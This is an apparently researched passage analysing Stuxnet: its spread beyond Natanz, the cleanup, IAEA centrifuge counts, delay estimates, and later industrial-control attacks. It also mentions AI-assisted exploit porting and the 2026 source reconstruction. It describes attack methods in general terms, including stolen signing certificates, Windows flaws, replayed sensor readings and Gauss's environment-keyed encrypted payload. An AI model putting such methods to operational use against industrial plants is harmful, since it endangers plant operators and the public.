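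The logs are stronger evidence against the escape story. Grooten reports that O Murchu concluded from them that all the infections began outside Natanz. The attackers put the worm on suppliers' computers themselves, starting in June 2009, a year before the supposed escape. The worm could still have entered Natanz from outside and then spread out again. But in the branch that caused most of the spread, the second organisation infected was the steel maker, so that branch could have reached the rest of the world without passing through Natanz.

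The story is also true only if the worm was meant to check its location before copying itself. No analyst has found such a check in the 2009 and 2010 versions, so a copy in an Indonesian office was doing what its developers had written it to do.

Part of the officials' account may still be accurate. The attackers released new versions in the months before the discovery, and the March version spread much further than the one before it. An official who knew that a recent change had preceded the outbreak could reasonably have called the change an error, and the story could have become simpler as it passed from programmers to the White House and then to a reporter.

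The logs broadly support Langner's explanation. Langner could not check Symantec's analysis because he had no access to the data, but he found it plausible. Symantec attributes the spread beyond the five organisations to their work with partners. The first infected computer at Behpajooh changed its network address after six days, which Kaspersky says may mean it was a laptop. However, the published entries do not record how the worm moved between computers, so they do not show how much of the foreign spread went through private connections and how much through laptops or USB sticks. Also, in Langner's example a contractor picks up the worm at Natanz, but the first infections in the logs are at the contractors' own offices.

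### What bystanders suffered

The first reported harm was the computer crashes in Iran. Beyond that, the owners of infected computers mostly had to find and remove the worm.

By late August 2010, 15 plants had reported the worm to Siemens, about a third of them in Germany. The 15 included chemical and power plants. Siemens said that the worm was gone from all of them, according to Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus*. DW's *Cyber worm* (2010) mistakenly placed all 15 plants in Germany. According to The Local's *Cyber worm found at German industrial plants*, only five of the affected companies had their headquarters there, and the others were in the United States, Asia and elsewhere in Western Europe.

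Siemens knew of at most about a tenth of the infected computers that had its automation software. Even its later total was only 24, whereas Symantec had received reports within a week from 233 computers with Step 7 in Iran and the United States alone.

The American oil company Chevron found the worm in its network in 2010 but did not say so publicly until November 2012. Rozenshtein (2012), in *Stuxnet Infected Chevron [Updated]*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the worm had apparently done no damage. A Chevron spokesperson said the company had dealt with the problem immediately and "without incident", according to *Stuxnet Infected (But Didn't Affect) Chevron Network In 2010*, by the Slashdot contributor Penurious Penguin. Mark Koelmel, a manager at Chevron, doubted that the US government had realised how far the worm had spread.

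Stuxnet was fairly simple to remove from an ordinary office computer but much harder to remove from one with Siemens software. Siemens distributed a removal tool made by Trend Micro. Even after using it, customers were not supposed to connect a previously infected engineering computer to their automation equipment, according to eWeek's *Siemens Distributes Sysclean to Fight Stuxnet Malware*. ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, warned in *Stuxnet Malware Mitigation (Update B)* that the tool could leave altered project files and database tables behind. It did not yet know whether these could cause trouble later, and it advised owners to decide with Siemens whether to rebuild the computer. Rebuilding a control computer can mean stopping part of a plant. No estimate of the total cost seems to exist, and Chevron's statement does not mention one.

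No physical damage outside Iran is known, and the worm's check for its target makes such damage unlikely. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a plant that did not know it was infected would have blamed a broken motor on ordinary wear.

### How the outbreak ended

Several measures worked against the worm from July 2010 onwards:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2010 | Symantec's software begins to detect the worm as a specific threat |
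| 16 July | Verisign revokes the certificate stolen from Realtek |
| 17 July | ESET finds a driver with a second stolen certificate, from the Taiwanese company JMicron |
| 20 July | Symantec begins to receive the traffic meant for the attackers' servers |
| 22 July | Verisign revokes the JMicron certificate |
| 2 August | Microsoft fixes the shortcut flaw |
| 22 August | New reports from Iran stop |
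| 14 September | Microsoft fixes the printer flaw |
| 24 June 2012 | The worm's own stop date |

The fixes and antivirus updates did the most to stop new infections. On computers with the fix for the shortcut flaw, viewing a USB stick no longer started the worm, and updated antivirus programs could catch copies that arrived by other routes. Siemens declared in September 2010 that the danger of uncontrolled spread through industry was over, but Symantec expected such a worm to keep spreading among computers that nobody updated. Industrial computers often go without updates because their owners hesitate to change a working system. Even ICS-CERT told operators to consult their supplier before installing anything.

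Revoking the certificates mattered less. It marked software signed with the stolen keys as untrusted, but it did not remove the worm from infected machines. The attackers were also already using a second certificate when they lost the first. Redirecting the server traffic kept the attackers from sending updates or receiving stolen information through those servers, but it did not slow the spread, because the worm could infect new computers without instructions.

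The stop date ended any spread that remained after almost two years of these measures. There are no figures for how many computers were still passing the worm on in June 2012, so the date's contribution is unknown. If VirusBlokAda had not found the worm, the stop date would have been the only general limit on its spread.

### Why the attackers could not recall the attack code

The New York Times reported that after the discovery, President Obama and his advisers discussed whether the operation was in jeopardy, and that Obama ordered the attacks to continue. Langner objects to such accounts, arguing that the attackers could not stop the sabotage on controllers they had already infected.

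Once the attack code was on a controller, it ran independently of the worm. To remove it, someone had to load a clean program from a clean computer. Langner says the attackers could at most have tried to stop the worm from infecting more controllers.

His claim is true of the worm as the attackers released it. They could perhaps have written an update that cleaned controllers, because the worm already contained code to remove its additions from a program before an engineer saw it. But someone would have had to carry the update across the air gap, and an engineer would then have had to connect the updated computer to every infected controller. The attackers would not have known whether it had worked, because the computers behind the air gap could not report back.

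The attackers also soon lost the ability to update the worm through their servers. Langner dates this to August 2010, when Iran blocked the servers. Zetter writes that the companies managing the servers' domain names had already cut off the traffic before 20 July. The attackers could still have infected a supplier directly with a new version, as they had done before, but security companies worldwide would have been watching for it.

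The stop date did not solve the problem either, because it kept the worm from infecting new computers but did not affect code already running on a controller. Iran's engineers could have removed that code at any time. Langner points out that they could have found a clean computer for the job without antivirus software, because an ordinary file search would have revealed the worm.

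## How much damage Stuxnet did at Natanz

The most widely cited estimate is that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010. Inspectors saw the removals, so there is little doubt that the plant lost an unusual number of machines. The claim that Stuxnet broke them rests on the timing and on what the worm's code could do. Nobody has separated the worm's effect on uranium output, or on the pace of the nuclear programme, from the effects of bad machines and other sabotage. Published estimates range from a five-year delay to a net gain for Iran.

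### What the inspectors counted

The best figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that monitors nuclear sites. Its quarterly reports separately list cascades that Iran was feeding with uranium gas, cascades under vacuum (whose centrifuges usually spin empty), and cascades that were only installed.

Each module of the plant had room for 18 cascades, or 2,952 centrifuges, and in this period Iran had centrifuges in three modules. A24, the oldest, ran fairly well throughout. A28 was still being fitted out. The trouble was in A26. In February 2009 Iran was feeding six of its cascades, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). By June the number had doubled, and then it fell back:

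| A26 cascades | Fed with gas | Under vacuum | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Albright and colleagues compiled the 2009 figures from the quarterly reports, and the last row is from a September report by the IAEA (2010). The January row is the important one. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), the inspectors wrote that Iran had disconnected "a number of centrifuges" in those eleven cascades, but they did not say how many.

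The total number of installed centrifuges at the plant hardly changed, so the disruption can't be seen in that figure. The total peaked at 8,692 in the November report and was 8,610 on 29 January, a drop of 82, or half a cascade. The January total equals 52 full cascades plus 82 machines. A24 and A26 had 36 cascades between them and A28 had 16 complete ones, so the IAEA seems to have counted the eleven disrupted cascades as if they were whole. The other 82 machines were probably what remained of a cascade in A28 that Iran was taking apart.

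The reports also give counts taken about three months apart, so they would not show a rotor that broke in a working cascade and was replaced within days. Albright and colleagues think Iran may have given priority to such repairs in the cascades that were enriching uranium, which would hide any damage to A24 and to the six working cascades of A26. The inspectors could not look for the worm either. An official close to the IAEA told the institute that Iran had never let them see the control equipment in enough detail to identify the controllers.

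### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Albright and colleagues published the estimate of 1,000 in December 2010, labelled it preliminary, and did not show a calculation for it. The IAEA's figures set only an upper limit on the visible losses. The eleven disrupted cascades in A26 held 1,804 centrifuges, and two cascades that Iran was emptying in A28 held another 328.

They point out that 1,000 centrifuges are about six cascades. Six cascades of 164 centrifuges hold 984, or 11 percent of the peak number installed. In the January report, the disconnected machines were spread over eleven cascades. If all 1,000 came from those, Iran took out an average of about 90 of the 164 in each, so the losses were not six complete cascades destroyed together, even though six A26 cascades were still out of service in August 2010 and one infected computer could have coordinated the attack on up to six cascades.

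The IAEA's surveillance cameras provide better support. In *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, the Washington Post correspondent Warrick reported that in six months between late 2009 and the spring of 2010, UN officials saw Iran dismantle more than 10 percent of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges and then bring in hundreds of new ones. Iran could not easily have hidden the removals because, according to Zetter, workers had to line up discarded centrifuges so that inspectors could check them for smuggled radioactive material.

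The cameras recorded centrifuges being removed, but not when or why they had failed. The speed attack cannot have damaged some of them. The IAEA found one cascade in A28 empty and another half empty, with about 246 machines missing in total, but A28 was neither enriching nor under vacuum, and the worm attacked only motors that were already running fast. Iran may have taken these machines as spares for A26, or found a fault in them. It is unclear whether the estimate of 1,000 includes them.

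### How many would have broken without sabotage

Officials close to the IAEA put the IR-1's ordinary failure rate at up to 10 percent a year, and Zetter estimates that Iran would normally have replaced about 800 centrifuges a year. A loss of 1,000 does not seem large by comparison.

The comparison depends on the period and on which machines are counted. If *N* centrifuges fail at a rate of 10 percent a year, the expected number of failures in *t* years is 0.1 × *N* × *t*:

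| Period | Whole plant (8,692 machines) | A26 only (2,952 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| 74 days, from the November report to 29 January | 176 | 60 |
| Six months | 435 | 148 |
| One year | 869 | 295 |

If the 1,000 losses were spread over a year and the whole plant, sabotage would have to explain only about 130 of them. If all the machines came from A26 and failed in the 74 days, it would have to explain about 940. Warrick's six months are the most sensible basis because that is how long the removals took. Over that period, 565 losses were above the ordinary rate if the whole plant is the right comparison, or 852 if A26 alone is.

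Even that range is uncertain. The 10 percent rate is an upper figure, and idle centrifuges presumably break less often than spinning ones, so there may have been fewer ordinary failures. Iran may also have let broken machines pile up since the summer and removed them together in the winter, in which case six months is too short. The ordinary failure rate may itself have included some sabotage, since the valve version was in circulation from 2007.

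Chance alone would not explain 1,000 centrifuge failures in six months. If centrifuges failed independently, a six-month total with an average of 435 would typically vary by about √435, or 21. A total of 1,000 would be about 27 times that far from the average. The calculation does not rule out a shared cause other than Stuxnet, such as a bad batch of parts.

### Did Stuxnet break them?

The timing fits fairly well. The rotor-speed version infected its first known computer, at an Iranian supplier, on 23 June 2009. If it had reached a controller at Natanz that day, it could have carried out at most eight attacks by the end of January. It probably took longer to get in, and Albright and colleagues allow months for this. The first drop in A26, from 12 working cascades to 10 by August, is therefore hard to attribute to this version. The valve version may have caused it, but Albright and colleagues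 wrote more than two years before that version was made public and did not consider it.

The March 2010 version of Stuxnet, which caused the worldwide outbreak, was released after inspectors had recorded the losses in January. If Stuxnet caused the damage in A26, an earlier version was responsible.

Iran's leaders confirmed a cyberattack but contradicted each other about the result. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the country's atomic energy organisation, said that Westerners had sent a virus to its nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which points to the middle of 2009. He said Iran had found it in time to prevent harm. Six days later Reuters reported that President Ahmadinejad had admitted the attackers caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ahmadinejad had more reason to minimise the damage than to invent it, so his admission is good evidence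 that there was some. Salehi's claim of an early discovery is harder to believe, because a staff member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed the findings of foreign analysts.

Ahmadinejad also blamed software that the attackers "had installed in electronic parts". This could be a loose description of Stuxnet or of equipment that had been tampered with. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish frequency converters at the Natanz pilot plant, causing limited damage.

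The main explanation other than sabotage is poor manufacture. Iran said it had made the centrifuges in A24 itself, but Albright and colleagues considered whether those had come from A. Q. Khan's network and A26 was the first module built from Iranian parts. They found no evidence of such a delivery. They also thought it unusual, though not impossible, for a second module to be worse than the first. Flawed parts would not explain why the machines lasted so long before they failed.

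On the other hand, a bad batch would easily explain why A26 suffered and A24 did not. Stuxnet explains this only with an extra assumption, such as that A24 had different controllers or converters, which the worm did not target. The empty cascades are also a problem for the sabotage theory. In November, twelve of the A26 cascades were spinning empty, if they were spinning at all, and by January eleven of the module's cascades had been taken apart. Langner notes that speed changes affect an empty centrifuge completely differently from one full of gas. Perhaps the damage came earlier, and Iran had stopped feeding these cascades because they were already failing.

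Albright and colleagues go no further than calling Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the damage, and Langner is just as cautious. Nobody outside the operation knows how many controllers the worm infected, and the problems in the inspectors' 2009 reports could in theory have had a completely different cause. Sabotage is still the more likely explanation, because the worm was demonstrably designed to damage these centrifuges and Iran's president conceded that an attack had succeeded. That remains an inference, and the figure of 1,000 is best read as the number of centrifuges removed during the attack, not the number Stuxnet destroyed.

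### Why uranium output rose anyway

Natanz's output rose while workers were removing centrifuges. The plant produced 1,808 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride from February 2007 to 22 November 2009. Iran estimated that it made another 257 kilograms by 29 January 2010, or 14 percent of the earlier total, in less than ten weeks. By then the IAEA had confirmed 159 kilograms of product in cylinders, and another 259 kilograms of gas of mixed enrichment was still in the equipment. But Albright and colleagues found that the higher rate lasted for months, so the increase was not just an optimistic estimate.

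Part of the explanation is that the cascades with problems were mostly not producing. In January, Iran was feeding gas into 23 cascades, 17 in A24 and six in A26, and these performed well that winter. Over its first 33 months, the plant had used 11.7 kilograms of gas for each kilogram of product. In the ten weeks to the end of January it used 9.8, if Iran's estimate is right. The Washington Post, as relayed by the Israeli news site Ynet, quoted a diplomat with access to confidential IAEA reports as saying that the Iranians seemed to be "working hard to maintain a constant, stable output" and had quickly replaced broken machines.

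Iran also made a large advance in enrichment in those weeks. On 9 February 2010 it began enriching uranium towards 20 percent at the pilot plant next door, and five days later it moved about 1,950 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas there, nearly everything the main plant had made. Samples reached 19.8 percent.

Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London made the best-known sceptical argument from figures like these. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that the evidence of the worm's impact is circumstantial and inconclusive, and that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. The inspectors' counts partly support this, since most of the disrupted cascades were not enriching when the trouble peaked. The publisher went further on its website, introducing the paper with the statement that the claim of a stalled programme is "easily refuted". The evidence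 is too inconclusive to show that, because although it refutes the claim that output fell, the plant could still have grown more slowly than it would have without the worm. In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Barzashka conceded that growth might otherwise have been faster.

The signs of lost efficiency are real but weak. Between February and August 2010, Iran used more gas per unit of output than in the previous three months. Centrifuges that break or vibrate empty their gas into dump tanks, where enriched and depleted uranium mix again, so an attack would be expected to increase the amount of wasted gas. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) suggested that much of the excess gas had ended up in those tanks. But it found that the excess had grown over the year to October 2011, by which time Stuxnet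 had long been public and Iran had had time to remove it. This suggests that Iran's IR-1 centrifuges could waste gas without being sabotaged.

In November 2010 Iran temporarily stopped all enrichment after widespread fluctuations in the centrifuges, and gave no reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in the subtitle of *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was to blame. Either new damage or a deliberate shutdown to clean the controllers could explain the halt. The worm had been front-page news for two months by then, so an operator who had found it would have had good reason to shut down and remove it.

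### How long a delay?

Estimates of the delay differ much more than estimates of the damage. Kaspersky suggested that Stuxnet may have set Iran back by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Langner estimated two years but gave no calculation. The New York Times' 2012 account of the operation cited internal US government estimates of 18 months to two years, though the administration had an interest in the operation's success. The newspaper had reported in January 2011 that the worm had disrupted and delayed Iran's efforts, and World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* relied on that article.

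A rough one is possible with the IAEA's numbers. In the 68 days to 29 January 2010, 3,772 working centrifuges made 257 kilograms of product, or about one gram per machine per day. Six cascades would make about 360 kilograms in a year at that rate. The rest of the plant could make up such a loss in

360 / (257 / 68) ≈ 95 days.

Losing six productive cascades for a year would set Iran back about three months. The delay could have reached two years only if the worm also kept Iran from using machines that it did not break.

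At the end of August 2010 the plant had 54 cascades installed and was feeding uranium hexafluoride gas into 23 of them. Had the other 31 run equally well for 18 months, they would have produced as much as the working ones did in two years. How much Stuxnet delayed Iran therefore depends mostly on why more than half the cascades stood idle, and how much of that was due to Stuxnet. Iran had plenty of gas. By early 2010 it had produced hexafluoride containing 371 tonnes of uranium, while the Natanz plant had used about 24 tonnes of the gas in three years. Perhaps its engineers did not trust the machines, or could not get enough of them to run properly, and Stuxnet could have contributed to either problem. Or perhaps Iran was not in a hurry, as Langner believes. In that case the idle cascades are little evidence of sabotage, and lost output did not delay a bomb by the same amount of time.

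A five-year delay is very hard to reconcile with any of this. The worm would have had to hold back both the centrifuges Iran had in 2010 and those it installed afterwards.

By contrast, in passages quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, Barzashka argued that Stuxnet was "of net benefit to Iran" if the government wanted a bomb or the ability to build one. She said the worm made the Iranians guard their plants better, so the next cyberattack would be harder. It also convinced the rest of the world that the programme had suffered a major setback, which let Iran progress quietly. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reported the further argument that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would not otherwise have found, and that both the number of centrifuges and the level of enrichment had risen since the worm was discovered.

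The point about better protection is plausible. But the growth after 2010 is poor evidence that Stuxnet helped Iran, since Iran was expanding before the attack too. Claims of a long delay have the same problem, because nobody knows how the plant would have developed without Stuxnet.

### Did the attackers want to do little damage?

Langner accepts that Stuxnet neither destroyed a large share of the centrifuges nor cut output by much. He replies to the sceptics that the attackers never meant to cripple the plant, either in the valve attack or in the campaign as a whole. He calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" and thinks it was also supposed to make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

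His strategic argument is that destroying all the working centrifuges at once would have set Iran back no more than the two years he credits to Stuxnet, and would have exposed the operation. He writes that in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, ready for use. He adds that Pakistan still got the bomb after an earthquake destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981.

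The 31 cascades that were idle in August 2010 held 5,084 centrifuges, so the 5,000 that Langner describes as in stock appear to be installed machines that Iran was not feeding with uranium. Twelve of those cascades were in A26, the module where the damage had been worst, and six of the twelve were not under vacuum. It is therefore doubtful that all the machines were ready for use. Iran had a large reserve and replaced the centrifuges it lost, but the reserve was probably smaller than Langner says.

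The code provides better evidence for Langner's thesis. The valve attack had limits on pressure and time, and the speed attack left the plant's protection system working. The developers wrote these features before they knew how the attacks would turn out, so the thesis is not merely an after-the-fact excuse for a disappointing result. Albright and colleagues independently reached a similar idea, noting in a footnote that alternating two different attacks every 27 days could imply a strategy of disruption instead of quick destruction. They concluded that the attackers failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number without being discovered.

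The thesis that the attackers only wanted to wear out the centrifuges makes failure hard to recognise, because breaking 100 would fit the plan, and breaking 1,000 would either fit it or be a welcome accident. McDonald and colleagues took the attackers' later change of method as a sign that the valve version had fallen short. Langner partly agrees, listing the possibility that it "didn't achieve anything" among the attackers' possible reasons for the change. The order to spin the rotors to bursting speed is also strange if the aim was only to wear them out.

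The estimate of 1,000 is also in tension with the idea of a stealthy attack, which should cause slow wear that blends into the usual breakage. Machines in eleven cascades of one module were disconnected within about ten weeks, which was conspicuous enough for the inspectors to record it and for Iran to rebuild much of a module. Either Stuxnet did more damage than a stealthy attack should have, or it did not cause all of this damage, leaving less for the thesis to explain.

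Langner says the attacks "drove Iranian engineers crazy", but he offers no testimony from any of them. Instead, he points out that Pakistan went from nothing to enriched uranium in two years, while Iran took more than ten. Most of those ten years had passed before anyone released Stuxnet, so the comparison can't be used to measure its effect. He also argues that Stuxnet's creators cannot have thought it a failure, because so many officials were eager to tell The New York Times about it. That shows the officials were proud of the operation, but they may have overestimated what it achieved.

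A modest version of the thesis holds despite these objections. The attackers avoided instant, total destruction and wanted the breakage to look natural for as long as possible. The code does not show how much breakage they hoped for.

### How the figure stands now

The most recent official statement still uses the old estimate. At the July 2025 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairman said that the worm had been used against Iran's nuclear programme, "reportedly destroying a thousand centrifuges". The word "reportedly" is appropriate, because Albright and colleagues had written that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines and that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation. Over fifteen years of repetition, their estimate has become a count of machines destroyed. Zetter was more cautious in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*,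 written after the April 2021 explosion at Natanz, saying that the attack "took out some of Natanz's centrifuges between 2007 and 2010".

Later attacks help put the damage from Stuxnet in perspective. Zetter writes that a fire and explosion at Natanz in July 2020 destroyed about three quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges. This reduced Iran's capacity to replace centrifuges, which Stuxnet had not affected. In 2026, American and Israeli strikes badly damaged Iran's key nuclear sites. Five months into that campaign, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to make up to ten bombs if it were processed further.

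## What other attackers and rule-makers took from Stuxnet

Anyone who found a copy of Stuxnet could study its payload, because every infected Windows computer held the payload as well as the code for spreading. Within weeks of the worm's discovery, criminals were exploiting one of the Windows flaws it used. The attack on the centrifuges was much harder to reuse, and no later attack on an industrial plant is known to have used code from it. Still, WTOP News described the worm in July 2026 as "a blueprint that bad actors could follow".

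### Langner's argument and its critics

Langner argues that although the attack fitted one plant, its methods for taking over a controller would work in many others. He points out that in the controllers themselves, Stuxnet used functions that Siemens had built in on purpose, not programming errors, and a manufacturer cannot remove such functions with a quick update. Siemens took until 2012 to fix one weakness in its engineering software that the worm had used, and others were still open when Langner wrote in late 2013. He counted about 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes at that time and expected all of them to study the worm.

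The main objection is that the hardest parts of the operation lay outside the code. Langner accepts this for Stuxnet itself, whose developers needed a state's resources to gather intelligence, get into the plant and, above all, test the program. He thinks they must have had a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, since they would have learned little from tests on empty centrifuges. Copying the program does not give an attacker the test plant or knowledge of a new target.

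Langner replies that a copycat would not choose an enrichment plant. Power stations and chemical plants use similar equipment from a few suppliers, so what an attacker learns about one plant helps in attacking another. He also estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, which an attacker who wanted publicity would not need to do.

Thomas Rid, then a reader in war studies at King's College London, was less worried. In The Register's *The cyber-weapons paradox* (2012), he argued that the more powerful a cyber-weapon is, the more limited its damage, because a program that reaches deep into one system is unlikely to harm any other. This is true of Stuxnet's finished payload, which would have been useless against a power station, but it does not refute Langner's prediction that attackers will write new payloads using the same methods.

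### Criminals and the Windows flaws

The flaws were easier to reuse because attackers could exploit them on ordinary computers without knowing anything about a plant. The most useful was the shortcut flaw, which Stuxnet had used to spread from USB sticks. By the end of July 2010, about two weeks after the flaw became public, Microsoft was seeing Sality, a widespread family of viruses, exploit it. Microsoft issued a fix a few days later, outside its usual monthly schedule. In December, Kaspersky found the criminal program TDL-4 exploiting another of the four zero-days, a week before Microsoft fixed it.

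Attackers kept using the shortcut flaw after Microsoft fixed it. Kaspersky detected attacks through the flaw on more than 19 million computers between November 2013 and June 2014. In March 2015 Microsoft issued a second fix because a researcher had found a way around the first.

Stuxnet is only partly to blame for this. According to Symantec's timeline of the outbreak, a variant of Zlob, a criminal program, used the shortcut flaw in November 2008, well before Stuxnet did. Kaspersky later found that Fanny, a spying worm from the same year, had also used it. But few people had noticed the flaw before publicity about Stuxnet made it widely known among criminals.

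Attackers can also obtain such tools without capturing a program in use. EternalBlue was an NSA tool for exploiting a Windows flaw. After it became public, other attackers built it into the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused havoc worldwide (International Committee of the Red Cross blog, 2021).

### Duqu and Flame were relatives, not copies

Duqu and Flame resemble Stuxnet because the same developers, or people who shared code with them, wrote parts of all three.

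The Intercept's *Son of Stuxnet* (2014) tells how the hunt for Duqu began in September 2011 with Boldizsár Bencsáth, who taught computer science at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. Duqu's code was so close to Stuxnet's that Symantec concluded its authors must have had Stuxnet's source code, the readable text that programmers write, which is hard to reproduce from the finished program. But Duqu was built to collect information from a small number of organisations, and it had no payload for controllers. It spread only when its operators told it to and deleted itself after about a month by default. Those limits were much tighter than Stuxnet's, perhaps because Duqu's operators could steer it over the internet.

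Flame, a much larger spying program that Kaspersky announced in May 2012, appears to have contributed code to Stuxnet rather than taken code from it. Kaspersky found one of Flame's components in the June 2009 version of Stuxnet. According to *Newly discovered stuxnet variant sheds light on virus development*, Symantec concluded from the valve version that Stuxnet's developers had the complete source code of Flame's platform, and that the two programs diverged in later versions.

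Both programs show that Stuxnet's developers could reuse the general parts of their work for spying, even though the centrifuge attack fitted only one plant. They are therefore not evidence that outsiders learned from Stuxnet.

### Later attacks on industry

The best-known later cases differ in how much they owe to Stuxnet:

| Year | Attack | What happened | Connection with Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|
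| 2012 | Shamoon, against the oil company Saudi Aramco | It erased the disks of office computers | Apparently Iran's retaliation; it did not touch controllers |
| 2014 | Irongate, an experimental program | It worked only in a Siemens simulator | Used the same trick of replaying normal readings |
| 2015 | Attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power for a few hours | Only followed it; the attackers opened the switches remotely by hand |
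| 2016 | Industroyer, against the grid in Kyiv | Part of the city lost power for about an hour | Also acted on equipment automatically, but with its own code |
| 2017 | Triton, against a Saudi petrochemical plant | The plant shut down, apparently by accident | Also altered controllers and hid the changes, but with its own code and on another make |
| 2022 | Pipedream, a toolkit for several makes of controller | US agencies disclosed it before any known use | Only followed it; packaged such attacks for reuse |
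| 2023 | Attacks on controllers at American water utilities | The attackers defaced the controllers' screens | Only followed it; the controllers had default passwords |

The malware Irongate is the clearest case of borrowing from Stuxnet. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Irongate recorded a few seconds of normal operation and played them back to the operator, as the valve version of Stuxnet had done. But it could not attack a real plant. Nobody has established who wrote it or why, though it may have been a researcher's exercise. In the other cases, a shared method is weak evidence of borrowing, because people who know controllers well could have developed it independently.

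Triton partly supports both sides of the argument. Its developers learned to reprogram another manufacturer's safety controllers, as Langner had warned somebody would. However, they set off an emergency shutdown that led to their discovery, which suggests they had not tested the program well enough. Pipedream fits Langner's prediction that attackers would package such methods into tools for less skilled users. The attacks on the water utilities fit his expectation that attackers would choose easy, standardised targets, although the attackers needed nothing from Stuxnet.

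His critics have been right about the most ambitious kind of attack, since no later program is publicly known to have spread by itself into a closed plant, recognised it and secretly damaged its machinery for months. Attackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 without attempting this, so one reason there has been no second Stuxnet may be that attackers haven't needed one.

AI may reduce some of the cost. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that researchers at the security company Forescout used the AI model Claude to adapt an attack from one WAGO controller to another. The adapted attack worked within hours, but the process ended up ruining the device. An attacker who wants a visible failure might accept that result, but it would have exposed a covert operation like Stuxnet. Claude reduced the work of adapting the code but did not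 solve the problem of testing it.

### The source code published in 2026

In September 2026, a researcher published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code online. According to Ernicke's *Cyberwaffe Stuxnet*, the researcher started from known copies of the worm that had been decompiled, meaning that software had translated their machine instructions into something closer to a programming language. The reconstruction includes many of the worm's components, such as the code for spreading, hiding and interfering with Step 7, with explanations of how they fit together.

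The reconstruction is easier to read than the machine code, but compiling a program discards the programmers' comments and usually the names they gave to its parts. The researcher had to supply new ones, and a wrong guess about what a part did could mislead a reader without causing a visible error. Ernicke quotes no outside experts, and no one seems to have published an independent check of whether the code is complete or accurate.

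The role of AI is also uncertain. Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, asks whether the researcher combined decompiled copies with AI. Ernicke does not mention AI. Its use is plausible, since AI can now do such work on other programs. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor (a tool for secret access) from the spying group Turla.

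The publication probably adds little to the danger from Stuxnet itself. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws long ago, and Ernicke notes that the industrial systems the worm attacked are out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code* adds that seeing the payload's full effects would require an old version of Windows, the right Siemens software and ideally the hardware. The researcher describes the project as material for education and defence. States have had capable analysts and copies of the worm since 2010, so people with less skill or time gain most from the publication, though it doesn't give them a test plant or knowledge of another target.

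### Gauss and the locked payload

Stuxnet's developers could have made their payload much harder to study. Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky announced in August 2012, carried an encrypted payload whose purpose Kaspersky could not determine. Gauss was related to Flame and infected at least 2,500 computers, mostly in Lebanon, where it collected passwords and bank account details.

Stuxnet used an ordinary target check, which compares a computer with a description inside the program. An analyst can read that description and learn what the target is. Gauss calculated the key to its payload from the names of folders and installed programs on the infected computer, so it contained no readable description of its target. The calculation gave the right key only on the intended machine, and the payload stayed unreadable everywhere else.

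An analyst without the target computer has to guess. With a million possible folder names and a million possible program names, there are

10⁶ × 10⁶ = 10¹²

pairs to try. If each guess takes 10,000 steps and the analyst's computers perform ten billion steps a second, the search lasts

10¹² × 10⁴ / 10¹⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

That is feasible, but it works only if the lists include the right names. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked outside cryptographers for help, but nobody is known to have decrypted the payload.

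A locked payload confines harm more strictly than Stuxnet's check did. A programming error can make an ordinary check accept the wrong plant, as Stuxnet's speed test might have done with some slow motors. With a locked payload, an error in the check would almost always produce a useless key. Locking the payload also keeps other attackers from copying it.

Encrypting the payload this way would have been difficult at Natanz, however, because a key needs exact values and Stuxnet's check accepted a range of them. If the attackers had tied the key to one engineer's laptop, the payload would not have unlocked after the engineer replaced it. Owners of computers infected with Stuxnet could eventually learn that its payload was looking for centrifuges, but encryption kept owners of computers infected with Gauss from finding out what its payload was meant to do. The encryption also confined only the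 payload, and Gauss still stole data from computers where the payload stayed locked.

### Conditions for a discriminating cyber-weapon

In 2017, Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argued that cyber-weapons, contrary to common belief, are not inherently indiscriminate. They proposed two technical conditions for a targeted cyber-weapon. The attacker must be able to direct it at explicitly designated targets, and it must minimize significant harm to everything else. They divided these conditions into more specific requirements, some of which Stuxnet meets better than others.

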